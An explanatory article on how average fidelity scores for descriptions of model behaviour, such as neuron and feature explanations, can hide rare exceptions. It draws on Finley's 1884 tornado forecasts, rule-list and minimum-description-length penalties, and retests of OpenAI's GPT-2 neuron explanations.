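# Why average fidelity scores miss the exceptions in descriptions of model behaviour

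## What does a fidelity score measure, and what is an exception?

A behaviour description is a sentence, rule or short program that states what an AI model, or one part of it, does on which inputs. Researchers write such descriptions because models are hard to read. A large language model, for example, consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them how the model will respond to a given text. The thing described, called the target, can be a whole model, a function, a neuron (one of the simple units that make up a network) or a learned feature (a pattern in the network's internal activity that researchers extract with a second network, a sparse autoencoder).

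Researchers usually test a description by calculating a fidelity score, which measures how well the description predicts the target's behaviour on average. The score shows how much error there is but not where it occurs, and all of the error may come from a few unusual inputs.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for description-writing methods, gives the example of a function that takes the name of a country and returns its capital, but returns "undefined" for any country in South America. Counting United Nations members and the two observer states, there are 195 countries, and 12 of them are in South America. The description "returns the capital" is therefore right for 183 of 195 countries, or 93.8%, and all of its errors are in South America.

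### How testers score a description

The tester chooses some inputs. A simulator, which can be a person or a model, reads the description and predicts the target's output on each input without seeing the real one. The tester then runs the target on the same inputs and compares its outputs with the predictions. With the inputs Japan, Kenya and Peru, a simulator that has read "returns the capital" will predict Tokyo, Nairobi and Lima. The function returns Tokyo, Nairobi and "undefined", so the description is right on two of the three inputs. If the description is a program, the tester can run it directly instead of using a simulator.

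A neuron or feature outputs an activation, a number that measures how strongly it responds to each token (a word or piece of a word). Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the established procedure for scoring an explanation of a feature. A language model reads the explanation and predicts the feature's activation at every token of several passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier that sorts passages by whether they activate the feature. The features they study are inactive on nearly all text, so whether a feature is active at all accounts for most of the variation in its activity.

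The score depends partly on the simulator. A simulator that treats Sydney as the capital of Australia will lower the score of a description that is correct about Australia. In a July 2024 post on the same kind of pipeline, the research group EleutherAI found that the size of the scoring model affected the scores even when the explanation stayed the same.

The choice of inputs matters at least as much. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) defines fidelity as agreement with the target under a specified evaluation distribution, meaning a stated population of inputs. Without that population, the score has no fixed meaning. For example, the description "returns the capital" scores 100% on European countries and zero on South American ones. For neurons and features, a common choice is top-and-random sampling, which mixes the passages that activate the target most strongly with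 a few random ones.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the predictions drawn from a description match what the target does, even when the target is wrong. It differs from accuracy, which is how often the target is right about the world. Burger, who works with surrogates (simple models that imitate a complicated one), points out that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce its target's errors.

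The capital of Peru is Lima, so the function's answer for Peru is a mistake if its job is to name capitals. Its accuracy at that job is 183 out of 195, or 93.8%. If the description is lengthened to "returns the capital, except for South American countries, where it returns 'undefined'", fidelity rises to 100% while the function's accuracy stays the same. The shorter description's fidelity matched the function's accuracy only because the description predicted the correct capital every time, so each mistake by the function was also a failed prediction.

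A description can also have a high fidelity score without capturing what makes the target good at its task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict a number, such as a price. Some surrogates matched their network closely but predicted less accurately than a simple linear model trained directly on the data.

### Agreement, correlation, precision, recall and F1

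*Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists accuracy, F1, squared error and correlation among the standard ways to compare a surrogate's outputs with those of the model it imitates. It also notes that the fidelity of a single rule may be the rule's precision. "Accuracy" here means accuracy at predicting the model's outputs, so we call it "agreement rate" below to avoid confusion with accuracy at the model's task.

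The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which the prediction equals the output. For "returns the capital" it is 183/195, or 93.8%.

Correlation suits targets with numerical outputs. The usual version, Pearson's, is 1 when predictions and true values lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activation is 8 in "don't stop", 6 in "won't stop", 0 in "bus stop" and 0 in "red hat", and that a simulator with the explanation "active on the word 'stop'" predicts 10, 10, 10 and 0. To get the correlation, we subtract each list's mean from its numbers, multiply the paired differences and add the products, which gives 35. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, 51 and 75. The result is 35/61.8, or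 0.57. The correlation is undefined if either list has no variation, as when a simulator predicts the same activation everywhere.

To compute precision and recall, we first have to decide what counts as a response. We count any activation above a chosen threshold for a feature, and any output other than "undefined" for the capital function.

Precision is the share of inputs covered by the description that trigger the target. "Returns the capital" covers all 195 countries, and the function responds to 183 of them, so precision is 183/195, again 93.8%. A tester can also estimate precision by having a language model write new inputs that fit the description and counting how many trigger the target. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses tests like this for features and likens them to precision.

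The target responds to some inputs, and recall is the share of those inputs that the description covers. The function responds to 183 countries and the description covers all of them, so recall is 183/183, or 100%.

F1 combines precision P and recall R in the formula 2PR/(P + R). Here it is 2 × 0.938 × 1/1.938, or 96.8%. When P and R differ, F1 is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. For example, a description with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average is 55%.

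### Two kinds of exception

The majority pattern is the behaviour that a target shows on most inputs of the test distribution. An exception is an input, or a small class of inputs, on which the target departs from that pattern. Exceptions are part of the target's behaviour, whether or not anyone has described them. For example, the function treats Peru differently from Japan even if no description mentions it. A description that omits an exception will be wrong on those inputs, and the kind of exception determines which measure's score drops.

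In one kind of exception, a rule that otherwise holds is suspended in some context, as in the South America case. A description that omits the context has lower precision because it covers inputs on which the target does not respond. Many features of language models have exceptions like this. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical feature that is active on "Tom" only when "Hello" comes before it. The explanation "active on the word 'Tom'" covers every passage that activates the feature, but it also covers passages where "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it. If the test data contains no passages of that second kind, the faulty explanation gets a perfect score.

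In the other kind of exception, the description is too narrow because it leaves out a rare extra trigger. Suppose the capital function also returned "Austin" when given the input "Texas". The description "returns the capital of any country outside South America" would still be right about every input it covers, so its precision would be 100%. But it would cover only 183 of the 184 inputs the function responds to, so recall would drop to 99.5%.

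*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) sorts most real failures of neuron explanations into these two groups. Describing a neuron that responds to flying birds as a "bird" neuron is too generic. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and an explanation that names only one is too specific. Explanations of EleutherAI's feature can fail in either way. Suppose "stop" occurs in a test text 95 times after "don't", 5 times after "won't" and 10 times elsewhere. The explanation "active on 'stop'" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 100/110, or 91%. The explanation "active on 'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 95%. Some descriptions fail in both ways at once. For the function with the Texas trigger, "returns the capital of any country" covers twelve countries too many and misses one input.

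The label depends on what the tester counts as a response. If a programmer wanted to know when the function fails, the response of interest would be "undefined" and the trigger would be South America. The description "returns the capital" would then miss all twelve cases, for a recall of zero. The choice is easier with neurons and features, because activity is the natural thing to count.

### Noise and real exceptions

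Some mismatches between prediction and output are not exceptions, because many targets, especially language models, can give different outputs on identical inputs. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open language model 1,000 times. They set the model to pick the most probable next token at every step, which removes the usual source of randomness, but still got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the serving software processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the machine adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. When the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts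 were identical.

A tester with the description "gives Feynman's birthplace as Queens" might have hit one of the 8 odd runs and recorded an exception. But the input was the same in every run, so nothing about it separates the 8 from the 992, and no improved description could predict them. A tester can settle such cases by rerunning the input several times to see whether the departure persists, as it does for Peru, which gives "undefined" every time.

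*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of chance variation in language models' test scores. Prediction noise comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the particular questions in the test. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. The capital function always gives the same output for the same country, so it has no prediction noise, but its score still depends on which countries are drawn. For 100 random draws, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is the square root of 0.938 × 0.062/100, or about 2.4 percentage points.

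A departure that persists is real, but it may still be an isolated mistake. If someone had mistyped the function's entry for Norway, the function would return the misspelt capital on every run. That would be an exception by the definition above, even though no rule produced it. In the benchmark that supplied the capital example, a language model carries out the lookup functions. It gave the right output for 91.2% of the inputs checked, so some departures there may be the model's own mistakes and not part of the intended rule.

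*A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) describes a rule-learning algorithm that separates exceptions from noisy data by searching for patterns among the exceptions, and then among the exceptions to those patterns. It produces a default theory, which is a set of rules that hold unless some stated condition applies. The twelve countries share a continent, so a single "unless" clause covers them all, but a lone misspelling fits no such pattern and a description can only list it.

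### Why rare inputs can matter more than their share

A fidelity score that weights all test inputs equally weights an exception by how often it occurs in the test set. The exception often matters more than that to readers of a description. The majority pattern may be easy to guess. Three or four trials suggest that the function returns capitals, so the South American clause is the part worth writing down. A reader's own inputs may also differ from the test distribution. If someone works only with Brazilian and Chilean records, all of their inputs fall under the exception.

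How much a wrong prediction matters also varies from input to input. In October 2025, OpenAI released figures on its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that about 0.15% of those users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A description of ChatGPT's replies that was wrong for all of these people and right for everyone else would be right for 99.85% of users, but useless to anyone who wanted to know how the chatbot responds to a person in danger. OpenAI gave sensitive conversations more attention than their share of the traffic. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the model's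 replies to people in distress, and cut the number that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%.

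## Why can a description score well and be wrong on every exception?

The agreement rate is an average over test inputs, so each group of inputs affects it in proportion to its size. Suppose that a share p of the inputs are exceptions. Let A_exception be the share of those exceptions on which the description is right, and A_ordinary the same share for all the other inputs. In a test on N inputs, the description is right on A_exception × pN exceptions and A_ordinary × (1 − p)N ordinary inputs. Adding these and dividing by N gives the overall agreement rate:

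A = (1 − p) × A_ordinary + p × A_exception

For "returns the capital", p is 12/195, or 6.2%. A_ordinary is 100% and A_exception is zero, so A is 93.8%.

### How much a score guarantees

If A is at most 1 − p, the description may be wrong on every exception, because correct predictions on ordinary inputs alone can account for that score. If A is higher, the description must be right on some exceptions. Setting A_ordinary to 1, its highest value, and solving the equation gives the smallest possible A_exception, which is 1 − (1 − A)/p, or zero if that number is negative.

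| Share of exceptions (p) | Highest overall score with every exception wrong | Overall score that guarantees half the exceptions are right | Lowest possible fidelity on exceptions if the overall score is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 2% | 98% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.95% | 0% |

A score of 99% is strong evidence that a description is mostly right about an exception covering a tenth of the inputs, but no evidence that it is right about one covering a thousandth. The tester usually does not know what share of inputs an exception covers. Random testing may not help much, since 1,000 random inputs will include only about one case of the rarer exception.

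Picking the description with the highest average can also mean picking one that ignores exceptions. Suppose 2% of inputs are exceptions. A blanket description that is right on every ordinary input and wrong on every exception scores 98%. A careful description that is right on every exception but wrong on 2.5% of ordinary inputs scores lower, at 97.55%.

Even a perfect "unless" clause can raise the agreement rate by at most p, and changing the test can move scores by more than that. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored explanations of features from a small language model on four collections of text. The mean detection score, which measures how well a judge model separates passages that activate a feature from random ones, ranged from 0.655 to 0.688, and the mean correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Neither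 measure is an agreement rate, so the comparison is rough, but a gain of one or two points from describing an exception would be hard to notice against such variation.

Researchers often average again over all the features they have explained, and the same arithmetic applies. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 features each. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. If the explanations of all ten were worthless, the average score over 4,000 features would fall by at most 0.25 percentage points. Zhang and Wang found that in some autoencoders the features that contribute most are also the hardest to interpret, so they recommend checking those features separately.

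### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists ran into this problem in the 1880s, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. From March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He usually made two forecasts a day for each district, most of them for a period of eight hours. In July he published the results, which showed that more than 95% of the forecasts had been correct. Pooled over all districts and months, the counts were:

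| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 28 forecasts of a tornado and 2,680 forecasts of no tornado, or 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that this way of scoring contained a "serious fallacy". Anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

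Tornadoes were the exceptions, making up 51 of the 2,803 cases (1.8%). Finley was right on 54.9% of them and on 97.4% of the ordinary cases, while the constant forecast of "no tornado" is right on none of the tornadoes and all of the ordinary cases. Switching to the constant forecast would have lost 28 correct tornado forecasts but removed 72 false alarms, for a net gain of 44 correct forecasts. If we treat the weather as the target, "there is never a tornado" describes it with 98.2% fidelity but is useless to anyone who wants to know about tornadoes.

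### Scores that correct for chance

Gilbert proposed giving a forecaster credit only for successes beyond what luck would produce. Many later scores do this with the formula (A − R)/(1 − R), where A is the agreement rate of the predictions and R is that of a reference method. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and one that does only as well as the reference scores 0.

Cohen's kappa is a score of this type. Its reference, R, is the agreement we would expect from randomly shuffling the predictions among the inputs. Finley forecast a tornado in 100 of 2,803 cases and tornadoes occurred in 51, so shuffled forecasts would correctly predict a tornado in about 1.8 cases and no tornado in about 2,653.8. That makes R 94.7%, and kappa is (0.966 − 0.947)/(1 − 0.947), or 0.355 when calculated from the unrounded inputs. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle derived this formula in 1888 while discussing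 Finley's table, and meteorologists now call it the Heidke skill score.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce had suggested another measure in November 1884. He imagined a forecaster who is infallible on some share of occasions and guesses at random on the rest, and he took the infallible share as the score. This equals the recall for tornadoes, which meteorologists call the hit rate, minus the false alarm rate (the share of tornado-free cases in which the forecaster predicted a tornado). Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. Tornado researchers still use the Peirce skill score. One reason, given in *Supercell environments using GridRad-Severe and the HRRR* (2025), is that it does not depend on how common tornadoes are, which allows comparisons between datasets.

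Both scores fix the fault that Gilbert found. The constant forecast gets a kappa of zero because shuffling identical forecasts changes nothing, so A equals R. Its Peirce score is also zero because it has no hits and no false alarms. Finley's forecasts now score higher than the constant forecast.

But a description that isn't a constant guess can still omit an exception. Suppose a moderation model reads 1,000 messages, of which 500 contain an insult. It flags 480 of those and nothing else. In the 20 insulting messages it lets through, the insult is part of a quotation. The description "flags messages that contain an insult" agrees with the model on 98% of messages. Shuffled predictions would agree half the time, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.96. The hit rate is 480/480 and the false alarm rate is 20/520, for a Peirce score of 0.962. Both scores are close to perfect, although the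 description is wrong about every quoted insult.

The correction has even less effect on the capital function. The function has so many different outputs that shuffled predictions would match it less than 0.5% of the time, so kappa is 93.8%, the same as the agreement rate to one decimal place. As with recall, the result changes if the tester counts "undefined" as the response, and both chance-corrected scores fall to zero. Finley's critics could score tornadoes separately from the start because tornadoes were one of the two outcomes in the table, but a tester who doesn't know about the South American exception has no reason to score it as a separate outcome.

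Another remedy is to choose a more demanding reference. Chance is relatively easy to beat, as EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)* notes, and forecasters can use other references, such as the usual climate. For the moderation model, the reference could be the rule "flags messages that contain an insult", so R would be 98%. A description that only repeats this rule would score 0, and one that adds the clause about quotations would score 1. Normalised simulatability gain, a measure for models' explanations of their own answers, uses a simulator that has not seen the explanation as its reference.

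Doolittle had little faith in his own formula. He thought Finley's mistake was to average over different kinds of prediction, and that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen, writing in 1893, preferred to report what followed each kind of forecast. In Finley's data, a tornado followed 28% of the tornado forecasts, and no tornado followed 99.1% of the others.

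### Squared error and explained variance

Similar arithmetic applies to targets with numerical outputs. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and true values. If a description is exact on ordinary inputs and off by an amount d on every exception, its mean squared error is p × d². Explained variance compares this error with V, the variance of the target's output, which is the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean:

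explained variance = 1 − p × d²/V

An exception therefore lowers explained variance in proportion to its frequency times its squared error. Suppose exceptions make up 0.1% of inputs. If the description is off by one standard deviation (the square root of V) on each of them, explained variance is 0.999. If it is off by ten standard deviations, explained variance drops to 0.90.

Squaring the errors makes rare but very large departures easier to notice, but not small departures that matter for other reasons. If a pricing model adds 1% to the bills of customers in one town, a description that omits the surcharge will lose almost no explained variance, even if the surcharge is illegal.

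When the output is 1 for a response and 0 for none, every wrong prediction has an error of 1, so the mean squared error is the share of predictions that are wrong. Explained variance can still be much lower than the agreement rate, because the variance V is small when responses are rare. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, V is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. An explanation that misses a tenth of those active tokens and is otherwise correct is wrong on 0.1% of all tokens. Its agreement rate is 99.9%, but its explained variance is 1 − 0.001/0.0099, or about 0.90.

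This protects against explanations that do well only because the feature is usually inactive. The same problem remains among the active tokens, since an explanation that misses only 1% of the activity has an explained variance of 0.99. Squared correlation also accounts for how rare responses are. In 1885, Doolittle proposed a score equal to the squared correlation between yes-or-no forecasts and events, and Finley's forecasts get only 0.142 on it.

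### Why length penalties make the problem worse

Researchers also want descriptions to be short. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), which treats explanations of a network's activity as compressed messages, adopts the rule "all else equal, prefer the more concise explanation". This rule does not favour leaving out exceptions, because a description that covers them is more faithful than one that does not, so all else is not equal. But when a method trades length against errors, a clause has to correct enough errors to justify its length, and a clause about a rare exception corrects few.

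The trade-off is easiest to see in rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules with a default at the end. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues look for the list that minimizes the sum of the share of data it misclassifies and a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, adding a rule raises this sum as much as misclassifying another 1% of the data. They fit their lists to records such as criminal histories, but the method could also describe a model if the model's outputs were used as the labels.

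Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in the best list must apply to a share of the data at least as large as the penalty per rule. Deleting a rule raises the error by at most the share of data that the rule handled and lowers the penalty by 0.01, so deleting any rule that handles less than 1% of the data lowers the sum of the two. The list could keep a clause for all of South America, which covers 6.2% of countries, but not one for Peru alone, which covers 0.5%. Collecting more data would not change this, because the limit is a share. With a million observations, the best list would still have no rule for an exception with 9,000 cases.

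The minimum description length principle sets a limit that relaxes as data accumulate. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain the principle with two people who have the same table, except that one person's copy lacks the column of outcomes. The person with the full table has to send that column in as few bits as possible. One way is to send a general theory, such as a decision tree, followed by a list of the cases it gets wrong. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

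Suppose the table has 1,000 observations with yes-or-no outcomes, and adding an "unless" clause to the theory takes 60 bits. Identifying a single exception takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and the receiver then reverses the theory's prediction for that case. Listing six exceptions takes 59.8 bits, slightly less than the clause, and listing seven takes 69.8. The clause therefore shortens the message only if it covers more than six exceptions, or more than 0.6% of the data.

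With 10,000 observations, listing an exception takes 13.3 bits, so adding the clause shortens the total description once it covers five cases, or 0.05% of the data. The number of cases needed hardly changes as the table grows, so the share of the data they represent falls quickly.

Quinlan and Rivest use a slightly shorter code, which leaves out the order of the exceptions because it doesn't matter. Not counting the few bits that state k, listing k exceptions among n observations takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With this code, the 60-bit clause saves bits only if it covers at least eight exceptions out of 1,000 observations, or six out of 10,000.

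The complete message includes every exception, either in the theory or in the list, but a person who reads only the theory will miss the ones in the list. Quinlan and Rivest state that their method leaves out patterns that are weak or appear in only a few cases.

Their experiments suggest that this can remove real structure. On two of six datasets, they judged that the resulting trees were probably too small. They then gave the data more weight relative to the tree, as if each observation had occurred several times. On the Endgame dataset, doubling the weight increased the tree's size from 15 to 35 and cut its error rate on new cases from 17.9% to 11.5%. At eight times the original weight, the tree grew to 71 but the error rate was 12.0%, so the extra branches brought no improvement.

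A fixed word limit is stricter, because more data doesn't relax it. "Returns the capital, except for South American countries, where it returns 'undefined'" has 12 words. Adding "and 'Austin' for 'Texas'" would make it 16, which breaks a 15-word limit no matter how many test results show that the function has this extra trigger.

### When an average is the right score

An average is the right score when every error does equal harm and the test inputs occur in the same proportions as the inputs in use. The expected harm per input is then the harm from one error multiplied by 1 − A, so the description with the highest A is the best choice. Suppose a company wants to replace a slow photo-sorting model with a short set of rules, and a clerk can correct any mistake in ten seconds. If the test photos are typical, the company can estimate from the agreement rate how much correction to expect, and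 it does not matter whether the mistakes fall on exceptions.

The ranking of the two forecasts can change when a missed tornado and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Finley's forecasts produced 72 false alarms and missed 23 tornadoes, while the constant forecast would have produced no false alarms and missed 51. Finley's forecasts therefore had 28 fewer misses but 72 more false alarms, which makes them the better choice whenever one miss does more harm than about 2.6 false alarms. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, observes that failing to forecast a tornado generally does more damage than a false alarm. He also distinguishes a forecast's skill from its value, which depends on the particular user's costs. Contributors to the Finley debate had already recognised this. Peirce gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, and a writer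 named Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast might justify a tornado warning.

The choice between the blanket and careful descriptions also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Per 1,000 inputs, the blanket description makes 20 errors, all on exceptions, and the careful one makes 24.5, all on ordinary inputs. The careful description is better if an error on an exception is at least 1.23 times as bad as an error on an ordinary input.

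A small difference in how common exceptions are in testing and in use can also reverse the ranking. If all errors are equally serious but exceptions make up 3% of the inputs in use instead of 2%, the blanket description is right 97% of the time and the careful one 97.6%. A tester who recorded A_ordinary and A_exception separately can recalculate both scores with the new value of p, provided that the fidelity within each group stays the same.

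Average scores also help protect against clauses that describe coincidences. Quinlan and Rivest note that a smaller, imperfect decision tree often predicts new cases better than one that fits all the known cases, because the perfect tree may reflect quirks of the data. If three of the inputs a tester has seen happen to share a property and an odd output, a clause about that property will improve the description's score on those inputs. But it will tend to lower the average score on fresh inputs, which gives the tester a reason to remove it.

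## What happened when high-scoring explanations of neurons were tested more closely?

In May 2023, OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 to write a short explanation of every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and to score each explanation. Other researchers then retested some of the highest-scoring explanations on inputs that the original test had rarely included, and found frequent errors. Later studies of learned features found similar problems.

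### How OpenAI wrote and scored the explanations

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) ran text from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded how strongly each of its 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400) responded to each token. The text consisted of 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). For each neuron, Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation at every token. GPT-4 replied with a short explanation, such as "days of the week".

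GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, predicting the neuron's activations on new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, calculated over all tokens together.

In its summary of the work, OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". It warned that even these explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. The paper credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that explanations were too broad.

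### Why the test mixed top excerpts with random ones

OpenAI tested the simulator with top-and-random sampling, using five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Researchers adopted this approach because most neurons and features respond strongly to very few tokens. If a neuron responds strongly to one token in 10,000, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens each have only a 6% chance of including any strong response. Otherwise, the score depends entirely on weak activity.

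Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used top-and-random sampling for this reason, although they thought random excerpts were better when the sample is large enough. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give another reason to include the top excerpts, which is that they show how well the method might work if each neuron had one meaning. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no simple explanation of everything a neuron does.

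Typical scores are low even with the top excerpts included. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and found an average score of 0.160. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write new explanations with OpenAI's original prompt, used the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and got 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons.

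Bills and colleagues found that scores for neurons are lower still on random excerpts alone, and Cunningham and colleagues found the same for features. Scores may drop because an explanation fits the strongest responses but not the weaker ones, or because the random excerpts contain too few strong responses for a good explanation to score well. These two possible causes are hard to separate.

With top-and-random sampling, a predictor can also score fairly well without information about which tokens activate the neuron. Chen calculated that a predictor given each excerpt's average activation, but no information about individual tokens, averaged 0.288 on the 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. A cruder rule, which predicts 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 for all other tokens, averaged 0.227 and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons.

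GPT-4 did not know which excerpts were the top ones, so it could not have used that rule. An explanation that names the right topic also deserves some credit for separating the two groups. Chen found that the explanations carry information, since a newer scoring model, Jev, averaged 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones. But a score of 0.2 or 0.3 on such a test is no evidence that an explanation correctly describes when the neuron responds.

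### A closer test of 300 explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) retested 300 of OpenAI's neuron explanations. They picked these at random from the explanations that scored at least 0.8, which covered about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on every word or phrase that fits the explanation and on nothing else, and they counted any activation above zero as active.

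To measure precision, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and to put each one in a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words and phrases that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the explanation. They also checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling, which they could check with a program.

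Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, for an average F1 of 0.56. On average, a neuron did not respond to about a third of the words its explanation covered, and the explanation did not cover half of the words that activated the neuron. The explanations still did much better than when they were paired with random neurons, which gave an F1 of zero.

The errors include many exceptions a reader would not expect. The neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for "color-related words" did not respond to "magenta". Another, supposedly for names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, responded to Einstein but not to Stephen Hawking.

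The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so a higher original score did not indicate a better explanation within this group. But all 300 explanations had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range. Explanations that score 0.9 may still be better than those that score 0.1.

The precision and recall figures also depend on the design of the test. Any activation above zero counts, so a faint response matters as much as a strong one, whereas the original correlation depends mostly on strong responses. The precision test gives each listed word the same weight, so "magenta" counts as much as "red". An explanation that is right about common colours and wrong about rare ones would therefore have higher precision on ordinary text than on this test. Huang and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how often an explanation is right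 in everyday use, but a better guide to whether a reader can trust it for any particular word.

The team also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. For example, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a "years" neuron with its value for a different year. If the model relied on this neuron for the year, its answer should have changed to match. They found little or no effect. An explanation could predict a neuron's activity perfectly even if that neuron hardly affects the model's output.

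### How a half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use an example to show why the original score misses such errors. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about 2001.

The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets those right. The score will suffer only if "2001" appears somewhere in the test. If a share q of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is:

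1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q when q is small

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", a test has a 0.5% chance of catching the error. In the other 99.5% of tests, the explanation can get a perfect score. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because the calculation ignores the top excerpts, and a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to also mention 2001.

Even if "2001" does appear, the score may not fall much. Suppose each top excerpt contains "2000" once, one random excerpt contains "2001" once, and both the neuron and the simulator are either fully on or fully off. The neuron is on for five of the 640 tokens, and the simulator predicts that it is on for six. The correlation is 0.91, well above the 0.8 that OpenAI used to pick its best explanations. In Huang and colleagues' test, about half of the sentences would contain "2001", so precision would be about 50%.

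Top-and-random sampling can also miss extra triggers. Suppose the neuron also responds to "pizza", but less strongly than to "2000". The five top excerpts would still all be about the year 2000, and the test would include "pizza" only if a random excerpt contained it. GPT-4 wrote the explanation from top excerpts only, so its input would not have included "pizza" either. This helps explain how explanations with scores above 0.8 could have an average recall of only 0.50.

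### The BERT illusion

The top excerpts also depend on the collection of text they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already shown this for BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron's activation and looked for the sentences that activated each neuron most.

Neuron 221 responded most strongly to sentences about the meaning of songs when tested on questions from Quora. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Its top sentences from novels included one about a character taking a document out of a briefcase and one about a character taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. An explanation based only on the Quora questions would have been about songs, and it would have failed on the strongest responses in the other two collections.

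To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four collections. Some sets contained a neuron's top sentences and others were random, and the annotators did not know which was which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed between collections, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

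The team also tried random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 numbers with random weights. Annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets for these directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a convincing description therefore did not distinguish a neuron from a random direction. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), so the two percentages are rough estimates.

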